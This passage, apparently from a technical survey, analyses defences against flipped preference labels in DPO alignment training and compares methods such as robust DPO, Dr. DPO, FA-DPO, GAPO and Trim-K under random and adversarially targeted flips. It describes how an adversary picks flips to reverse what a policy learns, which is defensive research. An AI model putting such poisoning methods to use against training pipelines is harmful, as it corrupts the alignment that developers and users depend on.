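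Random flips at rate $e$ shrink the expected signed sum by a factor of $1-2e$, and robust DPO exactly reverses this. Conservative DPO shrinks the sum by the same factor again, which leaves 16% of its original length at a flip rate of 30%. This second shrinkage may be why smoothing did worse than ordinary DPO in the film-review test, although smoothing helped when a reward model was trained first.

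Robust DPO also magnifies the random variation in the signed sum. In the earlier example of 10,000 pairs, flipping 30% of the labels shortens the signed sum from 2,000 to about 800, with a typical deviation of 92. The correction restores the length to 2,000 but increases the deviation to 229. Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound implies that robust DPO needs $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO on clean data for the same guarantee. That is about 6 times as many at a flip rate of 30% and 25 times as many at 40%.

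If an adversary has changed the direction of the signed sum, neither loss can turn it back. In the earlier three-pair example, flipping one label changed the sum from (2, 1) to (2, −1). Suppose the defender knows that one label in three is wrong and sets $e$ = 1/3:

| Labels and loss | Signed sum after rescaling | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, DPO | (2, 1) | (0.67, 0.40) |
| Flipped label, DPO | (2, −1) | (0.67, −0.40) |
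| Flipped label, conservative DPO | (0.67, −0.33) | (0.22, −0.13) |
| Flipped label, robust DPO | (6, −3) | (2.20, −1.23) |

The second weight has the wrong sign under all three losses. Robust DPO makes the error about three times as large, while conservative DPO reduces it along with everything the policy learned correctly.

For a log-linear policy without an extra penalty, ordinary DPO can achieve much of the effect of robust DPO. When the predicted probabilities are near 50%, multiplying ordinary DPO's $\beta$ by $1-2e$ gives nearly the same policy.

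### Losses that need no flip rate

A symmetric loss gives the right answer under random flips even if the defender doesn't know $e$. Its value on a label and its value on the opposite label always add up to a constant $K$:

$$\ell(z) + \ell(-z) = K.$$

Substituting this into the average loss on flipped labels gives

$$(1-e)\,\ell(z) + e\,\ell(-z) = (1-2e)\,\ell(z) + eK.$$

Random flips therefore rescale the loss and add a constant, neither of which moves the minimum. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) shows that the unbiased correction likewise only rescales the 0-1 loss, which counts errors, and adds a constant.

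In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply symmetric losses, such as the sigmoid loss $\sigma(-z)$, to preference pairs and call the method SymPO. They prove that, with enough data and full coverage of the possible responses, the learned reward ranks responses correctly, and that a correct ranking is enough to improve on the reference policy.

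However, ranking responses correctly doesn't preserve the strength of a preference. If 60% of labels on a group of similar pairs favour one response, an infinite reward difference minimises the sigmoid loss, just as it would if 90% did. Like a majority vote, the loss turns honest disagreement into near-certainty unless a penalty or early stopping limits the weights.

Nishimori and colleagues also argue that the method handles one-sided errors, such as those of an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses. They treat different flip rates for the two labels as a single average rate, because the two responses can be swapped. This works if the order of the responses in the file is arbitrary, but not if one position always holds GPT-4's response and the features reflect its style.

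For example, suppose the features are GPT-4's style and accuracy, and the more accurate response is always the truly preferred one. GPT-4's response is more accurate in 60 pairs, with $d$ = (1, 1), and less accurate in 40, with $d$ = (1, −1). The clean signed sum is (20, 100). If the annotator wrongly picks GPT-4's response in 16 of the 40 pairs, the sum becomes (52, 68). Random flips at the same overall rate of 16% would give (13.6, 68) on average. The unhinged loss, $1-z$, is symmetric and makes the weights proportional to the signed sum, so the annotator's errors would make the weight on style much too large relative to accuracy.

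**Dr. DPO.** Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, object that estimating a flip rate takes a lot of computation and may miss complicated patterns of error. They trained GPT-2-large on film reviews and found that flipping 40% of the labels at random clearly reduced DPO's reward, even when they lowered $\beta$. Their alternative, Dr. DPO, minimises

$$-\beta' \log\left(\frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(z_i)^{1/\beta'}\right).$$

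This method multiplies each pair's DPO gradient by $\sigma(z_i)^{1/\beta'}$, divided by the average of that quantity. Suppose the policy gives one recorded preference a probability of 90% and another 10%. The first pair's multiplier is then 3 times the second's when $\beta'$ = 2, 9 times when $\beta'$ = 1, and 81 times when $\beta'$ = 0.5. As $\beta'$ grows, the method approaches DPO.

The Dr. DPO formula gives more weight to pairs that the policy already fits, although the method is described as optimising against the worst case. It therefore acts as a gradual loss filter and has the same weakness as other loss filters when flipped labels have already shaped the policy. At $\beta'$ = 1, the Dr. DPO loss over the whole data set differs from the sigmoid loss only by a logarithm, so the same policy minimises both Dr. DPO and SymPO.

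**R3M**, by Bukharin and colleagues (2024), fits an error term for each pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe it as learning the errors together with the reward, on the assumption that few pairs have errors. The method adds a number $\delta_i$ to the pair's reward difference and charges a cost $c$ for each unit of $\lvert\delta_i\rvert$:

$$-\log\sigma(z_i + \delta_i) + c\,\lvert\delta_i\rvert.$$

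For a linear reward model, the best $\delta_i$ is zero if the pair's ordinary weight $1-p$ is below $c$. Otherwise $\delta_i$ grows until the weight falls to $c$. R3M therefore caps the weight of every pair at $c$. This limits the influence of any one badly fitting label, but many targeted flips can still add up.

### Flip rates that vary from pair to pair

People probably make more mistakes on long or confusing responses than on short, clear ones. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate a separate flip rate $\varepsilon_i$ for each pair. Their method, FA-DPO, minimises

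$$-\log\big((1-\varepsilon_i)\,p_i + \varepsilon_i(1-p_i)\big),$$

where the expression inside the logarithm is the probability of seeing the recorded label after a possible flip. A small logistic model predicts $\varepsilon_i$ from the lengths of the responses, how predictable their text is, and the policy's implicit rewards. Training starts with a warm-up, then alternates between updating the flip-rate model and the policy.

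The pair's weight is

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_i)\,p_i}{(1-2\varepsilon_i)\,p_i + \varepsilon_i}\,(1-p_i).$$

The weight is zero when $\varepsilon_i$ is 50%, and above 50% the pair trains the policy towards the opposite preference. If $\varepsilon_i$ has the same value $\varepsilon$ for all pairs, the weight equals the one RE-PO uses when an annotator's reliability stays fixed at $1-\varepsilon$.

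The same addition of weights before and after a flip shows how these losses differ from robust DPO. The table gives the shift as a multiple of $\beta\,y\,d$, for a flip rate of 30% and an R3M cap of 0.3:

| Loss | Correct label at 50% | Correct label at 90% | Correct label at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Robust DPO | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
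| Sigmoid loss | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| FA-DPO, fixed rate | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| R3M | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

With the sigmoid loss and FA-DPO, a flipped label has little influence once the policy strongly favours the correct response. The policy must first learn that preference despite the flips. If it has learned to strongly favour the adversary's choice instead, correct labels have just as little influence.

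FA-DPO has two further difficulties with targeted flips. Replacing $\varepsilon_i$ with $1-\varepsilon_i$ and $p_i$ with $1-p_i$ leaves the loss unchanged, so a true preference with few flips fits the labels no better than the opposite preference with many. The features used to predict $\varepsilon_i$ also don't include which response the label favours. The method can therefore learn that labels are unreliable when two responses differ greatly in length, but not that they are unreliable only when the label favours the longer one.

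*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) varies the correction within a response. They argue that a rejected response may contain correct reasoning and a preferred one may contain mistakes, so they weight individual tokens by how their probabilities rank within a training batch. Token weighting has no direct equivalent when one fixed vector describes the whole response.

They consider random flips and noise that is more common when the two responses have similar rewards. In the second case, a labeller picks the better response with probability $\sigma(\alpha\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the true reward difference. At $\alpha$ = 1 this is the Bradley-Terry model, so the supposed noise is ordinary disagreement. A smaller $\alpha$ shrinks all reward differences by the same factor without changing their signs.

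### Optimal transport and geometric anchoring

SelectiveRM, published in May 2026, compares labels with predictions for similar examples. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, match each recorded label $r_i$ with a prediction $\hat r_j$ at a cost of

$$\lVert \phi_i - \phi_j \rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j),$$

where $\phi$ is a frozen embedding of the prompt and response. A match is cheap if the two responses are similar and the prediction agrees with the label. The method matches only a chosen fraction of the data and ignores the rest, which should include many of the wrong labels. In an artificial example, matching 60% of the data excluded all the wrong labels.

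The fraction to match plays the same role as an assumed flip rate. The method, like a vote among neighbours, could fail when an adversary has flipped most labels in one neighbourhood, because the model's predictions there would agree with the flipped labels. It works on ratings of single responses, so using it on pairs would require a distance that allows for swapping the two responses.

*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, February 2026) describes GAPO, a geometric anchoring method that measures how sensitive each preference is to a small change in the policy. GAPO moves the weights a short distance in the direction that most reduces a training batch's average margin, then gives less influence to the pairs whose margins fall the most.

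With fixed features and responses of equal length, this could backfire. A pair's margin falls in proportion to how closely its signed difference vector agrees with the batch average. Randomly flipped pairs usually disagree with that average, so they would get more weight than correct ones. Targeted flips that dominate the average would get less weight, which would help. Cho and colleagues found that flipped pairs tended to get smaller weights when they trained language models, so the method may depend on features that change during training.

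When Mistral-7B was trained on UltraFeedback with 20% of the labels flipped at random, GAPO achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 27.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.4% for Dr. DPO and 25.1% for SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy. On the original labels, GAPO scored 35.7% and SimPO 32.1%. Flipping labels therefore lowered GAPO's score slightly more than SimPO's, and GAPO's lead over SimPO comes mainly from its better performance on the original labels. Its lead over Dr. DPO is smaller than the usual variation between training runs.

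Cho and colleagues also trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's data and flipped labels to favour shorter responses. When they flipped at least 20% of the labels, Dr. DPO ranked test pairs less accurately than ordinary DPO, while GAPO remained more accurate than both. This test is closer to a targeted attack than most tests of these losses, which flip labels at random or by a simple rule. Yang and colleagues also compared some of the losses under targeted flips.

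### Choosing a flip rate

Robust DPO depends heavily on an accurate flip rate. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) points out that most corrections either need the error rates in advance or need clean or repeated labels to estimate them. It proposes a loss for classification that avoids this requirement.

Published estimates for the same preference data can differ widely. Chowdhury and colleagues tried rates from 10% to 40% on HH-RLHF and got the best accuracy with 10%, the lowest value they tried. Pan and colleagues used confident learning to flag suspicious labels in several data sets. The table shows how much robust DPO would multiply the signed sum if a defender used these estimates, along with the disagreement rate from *PLC-DPO*:

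| Data set | Estimate based on | Flip rate | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Accuracy of the trained policy | 10% | 1.25 |
| HH-RLHF | Confident learning | 39.0% | 4.5 |
| SHP | Confident learning | 47.8% | 22 |
| UltraFeedback | Confident learning | 6.1% | 1.14 |
| UltraFeedback | Disagreement with another reward model | 22.9% | 1.85 |

The high figures for HH-RLHF and SHP are probably not flip rates. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 examples for HH-RLHF, twice its number of pairs, which suggests that they labelled each response separately as preferred or rejected. Without seeing the alternative, one often cannot tell whether a response was preferred.

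*ROPO* (2024) cites estimates of 20% to 40% noise across preference data, but counts ambiguous preferences as noise. Correcting for all of them would exaggerate honest preferences. In the earlier estimate for Lv and colleagues' research reports, about 83% of labels favoured the more popular one. A defender who took the other 17% for random flips would calculate a true share of

$$\frac{0.83 - 0.17}{1 - 2 \times 0.17} = 1.$$

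The correction would turn an 83–17 split into unanimity and imply an infinite reward difference.

Overestimating the rate can also do more harm than ignoring the flips. In the earlier example, random flips at a rate of 10% reduced a 70% share to 66%. Robust DPO would learn the following from a large group of such pairs:

| Assumed flip rate | Share learned | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66% | 0.66 |
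| 10% (correct) | 70% | 0.85 |
| 20% | 77% | 1.19 |
| 30% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 34% or more | 100% | No finite value |

Tests of accuracy may not reveal a wrong flip rate. When Natarajan and colleagues deliberately set the rate wrong by up to 40 percentage points, classification accuracy usually stayed close to its level with the correct rate. For a log-linear policy, changing the assumed rate mainly rescales the rewards, and rescaling doesn't change which response scores higher. Accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore a poor guide to the right flip rate, which still matters because reinforcement learning depends on the size of the rewards.

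Some methods estimate the flip rate from corrupted labels by assuming that the true labels of certain examples are known. A defender could do the same with pairs on which all honest people would agree, and count any disagreement as a flip, but an adversary could avoid those pairs.

A single average flip rate does little against concentrated flips. In the earlier example, the adversary flipped 200 labels in a group of 300 unanimous pairs. If the full data set has 160,000 pairs, the overall flip rate is 0.125%, so robust DPO would multiply the signed sum by only 1.0025. Within the group, the flip rate is two-thirds and the correct multiplier is −3, which would turn the recorded total of −100 back into +300. To use that multiplier, the defender would have to know which group the adversary attacked.

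## Trimming the preference pairs that could do most harm

A defender who cannot tell which labels an adversary flipped can still calculate how much harm each possible flip could do. With fixed features, a flip shifts the gradient by a constant vector, and the defender can compute its length before training. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues used this fact to build two defences for DPO. Trim-K removes the K pairs whose flips would shift the gradient most, whether or not their labels were flipped, and Soft-Trim-K gives those pairs less weight.

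A search for flipped labels would often fail. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) calculated how reliably a flip can be detected from a single label. If a defender knew that 70% of people prefer the first response, and the label was as likely to be flipped as not, the best possible test for a flip would still be wrong 30% of the time. A defender can find every flip among $n$ pairs only if the true reward differences are roughly $\log n$ or larger. For 160,000 pairs that is about 12, which means that 99.9994% of people agree on which response in a pair is better.

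### Scores and weights

The score of pair $i$ is

$$s_i = \beta\,\lVert d_i \rVert.$$

Each pair's score is the length of the gradient shift, which flipping labels cannot change. Trim-K sorts the pairs by this score, removes the K highest-scoring pairs and runs ordinary DPO on the rest.

In their experiments, Yang and colleagues scaled every feature vector to length 1, so the score depends only on how similar the two responses are. With $\beta$ = 1, a score of 0.8 corresponds to a cosine of 0.68 between the feature vectors, and a score of 1.5 to a cosine of about −0.13. Trim-K therefore removes comparisons between very different responses, perhaps a refusal and a full answer to the same request. The model may learn a lot from such comparisons.

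Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but multiplies the loss on the pair with rank $r \le K$ by

$$w = e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau},$$

where rank 1 has the highest score. Pairs below the top K keep a weight of 1. With K = 10 and $\tau$ = 10, the top pair gets a weight of 0.37 and the tenth a weight of 0.90. A very small $\tau$ gives Trim-K, and a very large one gives ordinary DPO. The weights depend on rank alone, so ten pairs with identical scores would get ten different weights.

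Because the scores ignore the labels, neither method singles out minority opinions as loss filters do. If 300 pairs have nearly the same difference vector and their labels split 70–30, Trim-K will usually keep or remove the whole group. But if an adversary has flipped the labels of 200 of the 300 pairs and the group's scores fall below the cut-off, the wrong majority stays in the data.

Statisticians have weighted examples by their inputs alone since the 1970s. Yu, Yao and Bai (2014), in *Robust Linear Regression*, describe a method by Mallows that gives less weight to examples with unusual inputs. It cannot distinguish the harmful ones from those that fit the general pattern, so it wastes good data. *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities* (2016) mentions a stricter rule, which Croux, Haesbroeck and Joossens suggested in 2008. The rule drops any example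 whose inputs lie too far from the centre of the data, measuring distance relative to the spread in each direction.

Trim-K does not adjust for spread in this way. If few pairs differ on some feature, even a short difference vector along it can change the fitted weights considerably and still get a low score. The score measures the shift in the gradient, which is only indirectly related to the shift in the weights.

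### Clean bias and surviving flips

Yang and colleagues measure each defence against ordinary DPO trained on the full data set with clean labels. Let $F$ be that average loss, $F_G$ the average clean loss on the set $G$ of pairs that Trim-K keeps, and $\tilde F_G$ the loss on the same pairs with their recorded labels. The error in the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla \tilde F_G - \nabla F = \underbrace{(\nabla F_G - \nabla F)}_{\text{clean bias}} + \underbrace{(\nabla \tilde F_G - \nabla F_G)}_{\text{surviving flips}}.$$

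The clean bias is the price of discarding data, and the defender pays it even if nobody has flipped a label. Write $\bar g_{\text{kept}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{removed}}$ for the average clean gradients of the kept and removed pairs. Since the full data set is a mixture of the two groups,

$$\nabla F_G - \nabla F = \frac{K}{N}\left(\bar g_{\text{kept}} - \bar g_{\text{removed}}\right).$$

A pair's gradient is never longer than its score. With the scores in descending order, $s_{(1)}$ to $s_{(N)}$, the clean bias is therefore at most

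$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)} + K s_{(K+1)}}{N}.$$

The adversary may have spent all K flips on pairs that Trim-K kept. Each of these shifts the sum of the gradients by at most $s_{(K+1)}$, and the average runs over $N-K$ pairs, so the surviving flips contribute at most

$$\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}.$$

For example, a dataset might have 100 pairs, with K = 10, where the ten highest scores are all 1.5 and the eleventh is 0.8. The clean bias is then at most (15 + 8)/100 = 0.23, and the surviving flips add at most 8/90, or about 0.09. The total error in the gradient is at most 0.32, whichever ten labels the adversary flips, even if the adversary knows the defence.

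### From the gradient to the policy

Even if the error in the gradient is bounded, the trained weights can end up far from those that clean labels would have produced. On a flat loss, a constant error would push the weights further at every step, without limit. Yang and colleagues therefore need the loss to curve upwards in every direction in which training moves the weights.

Suppose the curvature is at least $\mu$, the gradient error is at most $\Delta$ and the step size is $\eta$. Compare clean and attacked training from the same starting point. At each step, the curvature shrinks the distance between the two sets of weights by a factor of at least $1-\eta\mu$, while the error adds at most $\eta\Delta$. The two effects balance at a distance of $\Delta/\mu$, so after any number of steps

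$$\lVert \theta_{\text{attacked}} - \theta_{\text{clean}} \rVert \le \frac{\Delta}{\mu}.$$

For a log-linear policy with feature vectors no longer than 1, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies is at most half the square of this distance.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The policy is log-linear.
- Training uses the whole data set at each step, with a step size of at most $1/\beta^2$.
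- The weights stay within a distance $R$ of the reference policy's weights in both runs. Further out, the logistic loss can become almost flat.
- The kept difference vectors cover every direction in which either run moves the weights.
- K is at least the true number of flips. Setting it too high discards more clean data than necessary.

The curvature $\mu$ is $\beta^2$ times two factors. One is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $d_i d_i^\top$ over the kept pairs, which measures how well they cover the least-covered direction. The other is the smallest value of $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$ for any kept pair anywhere in the region. With a log-linear reference policy, that minimum occurs at $z = R\,s_{(K+1)}$ and decreases exponentially as $R$ grows.

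This makes the numerical guarantee extremely weak. On SHP, the clean weights ended up about 20 from the reference, so $R$ has to be at least 20. With $s_{(K+1)}$ = 0.8, $z$ is then 16 and the second factor is about 0.0000001. A gradient error of 0.32 would give an upper bound of more than four million on the distance between the two runs' weights. The assumption that both runs stay within 20 of the reference already limits this distance to 40.

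### Adding a quadratic penalty

Yang and colleagues note that $\mu$ can be small, and they offer versions of both defences with a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$. This increases the curvature from $\mu$ to $\mu+\lambda$. It also pulls the weights towards the reference, which clean DPO does not do, and so adds up to $\lambda R$ to the clean bias. The limit becomes

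$$\frac{\Delta + \lambda R}{\mu+\lambda}.$$

This is a weighted average of the old limit $\Delta/\mu$ and the radius $R$. The penalty therefore improves the guarantee only if $\Delta/\mu$ is larger than $R$, and it can never bring the limit below $R$. With $R$ = 20, $\Delta$ = 0.32 and negligible $\mu$, the limit is about 340 for $\lambda$ = 0.001, the value Yang and colleagues used, and about 23 for $\lambda$ = 0.1. A very strong penalty brings the limit close to 20, but it holds the policy so near its starting point that the policy also learns little from correct labels.

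### The same bound without a defence

The guarantee shows that Trim-K limits the damage from flips, but so does ordinary DPO. If a defender removes nothing, there is no clean bias, and K flips shift the average gradient by at most

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}.$$

In the example this is 15/100 = 0.15, less than half the limit for Trim-K. The table also includes Soft-Trim-K with $\tau$ = 10, assuming that all 90 lower-ranked pairs have a score of 0.8:

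| Method | Clean bias at most | Effect of flips at most | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Trim-K | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

The bound on Trim-K's clean bias is at least as large as the bound for ordinary DPO, whatever the scores are. It equals $\sum_{j\le K} s_{(j)}/N$, which is the entire bound for ordinary DPO, plus terms that are all positive or zero.

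Choosing different weights would not help either. Suppose a defence gives pair $i$ a share $p_i$ of the total weight, where ordinary DPO gives it $1/N$. If the defender bounds each pair's effect by its score alone, the pair adds $\lvert p_i - 1/N\rvert\,s_i$ to the clean bias, and an adversary who flips it adds another $p_i s_i$. The two terms sum to at least $s_i/N$, the effect of the same flip on ordinary DPO. This holds for Soft-Trim-K and any other fixed set of weights.

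In the example, bounding the weights instead of the gradients does not favour Trim-K, even though trimming changes the curvature. The full loss includes the kept pairs, so its curvature is at least $(N-K)/N$ times that of the trimmed loss. This gives a limit of $0.17/\mu$ for ordinary DPO and $0.32/\mu$ for Trim-K, with the same $\mu$. Adding the same quadratic penalty to both does not favour Trim-K either. With $R$ = 20 and $\lambda$ = 0.1, the limits are about 21.5 for ordinary DPO and 23 for Trim-K.

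None of this contradicts the theorems. Yang and colleagues write that the guarantee "does not rank robust DPO methods" and do not claim it predicts which method will do best against a particular attack. They also say that Soft-Trim-K does not always improve on Trim-K's worst-case bias.

### When the actual clean bias is small

The score-only limit assumes that the kept and removed pairs pull the weights as hard as possible in opposite directions. If they pull in similar directions, the clean bias is much smaller. Yang and colleagues' main theorem uses the largest actual clean bias in the training region. In the example, Trim-K has a better guarantee than ordinary DPO if that value is below about 0.06 (0.15 − 0.09).

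An example with one feature shows how much this matters. The ten long pairs differ by 1.5 on the feature, the other ninety differ by 0.8, and $\beta$ = 1. At the start of training, each pair pulls the weight up or down by half its difference, depending on which response the labeller preferred. The table gives the average pull. For each method, the adversary chooses the ten flips that cause the largest error.

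| Clean labels | Pull with clean labels | DPO after ten flips | Trim-K after ten flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 pairs pull up | 0.435 | 0.285 (error 0.150) | 0.311 (error 0.124) |
| The ten long pairs and ten short ones pull down, eighty pull up | 0.205 | 0.355 (error 0.150) | 0.400 (error 0.195) |

When all the pairs agree, the long ones are largely redundant, so removing them loses little information and stops the adversary from flipping the most influential labels. In the other case, the long pairs provide much of the evidence against the majority. Trim-K deletes that evidence, and the adversary then flips the ten short pairs that still oppose the majority.

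A defender cannot reliably use the recorded labels to tell these cases apart, because the adversary may have flipped the labels on the long pairs. Measuring the clean bias would require clean labels. The case for trimming therefore rests on experiments. Trim-K worked well when the flips fell on the highest-scoring pairs, but without a penalty it did worse than ordinary DPO against a targeted attack.

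## Defences compared under random and targeted flips

The most direct comparison of defences for preference labels is in the paper that introduced Trim-K, where Yang and colleagues trained ten versions of DPO on the same pairs. The versions included robust DPO and Dr. DPO, which allow for wrong labels, and WDPO and KLDPO, which come from research on distribution shift, where a model's users have different preferences from the people who labelled its training data.

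### The experiment

The training set was 160,000 pairs from SHP with 384 frozen features per response, so the policy was log-linear. Every method started from the same reference policy, used $\beta$ = 1 and trained for 100,000 steps. Besides a run on clean labels, there were three attacks, each of which flipped 48,000 labels (30%):

- Random flips fell on every pair with equal probability. The results are averages over ten draws.
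- Top-impact flips fell on the pairs with the longest difference vectors, which are exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes.
- Targeted flips aimed to reverse what the policy would learn from clean labels.

If $\theta^*$ is the vector of weights that DPO learns from clean labels, the target of the third attack was

$$\theta^\dagger = 2\theta_{\text{ref}} - \theta^*,$$

which lies on the opposite side of the reference policy at the same distance. Reversing $\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}$ also reverses the signed sum that the fitted model predicts, so an adversary who reaches this target has turned $S$ into $-S$. The adversary chose flips one at a time, always taking the pair whose shift vector lined up best with the part of the gradient still to be cancelled. After 48,000 flips, 9.4% of that gradient remained, so the attack came close to a full reversal. Random flips at the same rate only shrink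 the signed sum to about 40% of its length.

Yang and colleagues measured how far each policy was from the one trained on clean labels. For each of 5,000 held-out prompts, they used the two responses from the pair and 98 drawn from elsewhere in the data as candidates. Each policy assigns probabilities to these 100 candidates, and the score is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the clean policy's probabilities. A score of zero means the two policies assign the same probabilities. The score doesn't measure answer quality, and because it averages over thousands of prompts, an attack that promoted a single response would barely change it.

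| Method | Clean labels | Random flips | Top-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Regularised DPO | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Regularised Trim-K | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Regularised Soft-Trim-K | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
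| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

The trimming methods and robust DPO received the true number or rate of flips in every column. On clean labels this value is zero, so without a penalty these methods are identical to DPO.

The same group designed the targeted attack, the trimming methods and the comparison. They call the 30% flip rate a "severe stress test" and do not suggest that real attacks are this large. The results in the targeted column also come from a single attack on one data set.

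### Robust DPO under a reversed signed sum

Robust DPO was the best method under random flips and the worst under targeted ones because of how it rescales the signed sum. At an assumed flip rate of 30%, it multiplies the sum by 2.5, which undoes the shrinkage caused by random flips. After the targeted attack, the sum is close to $-S$, so robust DPO trains on roughly $-2.5S$. Its weights ended 54 to 58 away from the clean weights, compared with 30.7 for ordinary DPO.

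Yang and colleagues did not test conservative DPO. It would multiply the reversed sum by 0.4, so it should do much better than robust DPO under this attack, but it would also learn less from correct labels.

Dr. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy already fits, and after this attack those include many flipped pairs. It also did worse than undefended DPO under random flips, although Cho and colleagues found it competitive under such flips when they trained a language model. Yang and colleagues fixed its parameter $\beta'$ at 1 and did not report searching for a better value. Dr. DPO's near-zero divergence on clean labels is surprising, because at $\beta' = 1$ it should reweight pairs even when every label is correct.

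### Why WDPO and KLDPO hardly react to the flips

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, developed WDPO and KLDPO for users whose preferences differ from the labellers' because of region, culture or changing times. Both methods train against the worst case among data distributions $P$ close to the training distribution $P_0$:

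$$\min_\theta \ \max_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(\theta)\big].$$

The two methods differ in the distance $D$. KLDPO uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so the worst case can reweight existing examples. WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, so the worst case can also move examples to nearby positions, subject to a penalty. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this penalty may not match what people consider similar, and that preference labels can be systematically wrong.

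Xu and colleagues proved that for log-linear policies the error in the fitted weights shrinks at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$ as the number of preference pairs $n$ grows. They also trained Llama models with one to eight billion parameters on preferences from one reward model and evaluated them on other objectives, where WDPO and KLDPO both beat DPO. Their work concerns shifts in preferences and doesn't address flipped labels. *TPO* (2026), which presents a later method for distribution shift, likewise classifies WDPO and KLDPO as protection against shift, and robust DPO and Dr. DPO as protection against noise.

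In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, WDPO and KLDPO had the two lowest divergences under targeted flips. But their scores stayed between 0.089 and 0.107 whatever happened to the labels. Both this narrow range and the formulas suggest that the policies learned little from the labels.

For WDPO, Yang and colleagues added this penalty to the average loss:

$$2\rho\,\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-z_i)^2\big]\,\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2.$$

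Near the reference policy, $\sigma(-z_i)^2$ is about 1/4. WDPO used $\rho$ = 0.01, so its penalty there was about $0.005\,\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$. The regularised trimming methods used $0.0005\,\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$, so WDPO penalised departures from the reference policy about ten times as strongly.

KLDPO multiplies the loss on each pair by $e^{(\ell_i-\bar\ell)/0.05}$, capped at 10, where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss in the batch. Badly fitted pairs therefore get more weight, the reverse of Dr. DPO. Take a large group of pairs with the same difference vector, in which a share $p$ of the labels favour the first response. If the policy's margin for that response is $z$, the minority labels have a loss larger by exactly $z$. While the cap is not reached, the two sides balance when

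$$p\,(1-\sigma(z)) = (1-p)\,\sigma(z)\,e^{z/0.05}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z = \frac{1}{21}\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For a 70–30 split, ordinary DPO would learn a margin of 0.85 and recover the 70%, while KLDPO would learn a margin of 0.04, which corresponds to 51%.

Yang and colleagues do not report a score for the untrained reference policy, but their other results allow a rough estimate. In the runs where they report both the divergence and the distance from the clean weights, the divergence is 0.00024 to 0.00032 times the squared distance. The reference policy is about 20 from the clean weights, so its divergence should be roughly 0.10 to 0.13. If so, the reference policy, which ignores the preference labels, would have done about as well under targeted flips as the best defence in the table.

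The quadratic penalty works the same way, but more weakly. It lowered the divergence under targeted flips from 0.289 to 0.130, and trimming lowered it further to 0.118, so the penalty accounts for about 93% of the improvement. On clean labels, however, the penalty caused a divergence of 0.069, which is more than undefended DPO had when 30% of its labels were flipped at random.

The penalty also had the advantage of a reference policy that Yang and colleagues had fitted to the same 160,000 pairs with their clean labels, so the penalty pulled the weights towards a point that the adversary could not influence. A defender who has only corrupted labels would need to find a reference policy elsewhere.

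### Which pairs trimming removed

The top-impact attack is the best possible case for Trim-K, because the defence deletes every flipped pair and no others. Trim-K's divergence of 0.018 is the same as when it trims 30% of the data and all labels are correct, so the remaining error comes entirely from lost data. An adversary who knew about the defence would have no reason to flip these pairs.

In the targeted attack, Trim-K removed 48,000 pairs, of which 20,232 (42%) had flipped labels and 27,768 had correct ones. Among the pairs whose difference vector is not zero, trimming reduced the share of flipped labels only from 38.5% to 36.2%.

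The flipped pairs that Trim-K removed were the longer ones, and they made up 59% of the attack's total score. With the penalty in place, removing them gave a small benefit. To check that this benefit came from the score, Yang and colleagues compared regularised Trim-K with a version that removed the same number of pairs at random, leaving out the pairs with zero vectors. They repeated the comparison ten times:

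| Labels | Extra divergence from trimming at random |
|---|---|
| Top-impact flips | +0.0278 |
| Targeted flips | +0.0090 |
| Random flips | −0.0038 |
| Clean labels | −0.0086 |

Under the top-impact and targeted attacks, choosing pairs by score worked better than choosing at random in all ten trials. With random flips or clean labels, it worked worse, because the highest-scoring pairs are informative and no more likely than others to be mislabelled.

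### Smaller attacks and a wrong flip budget

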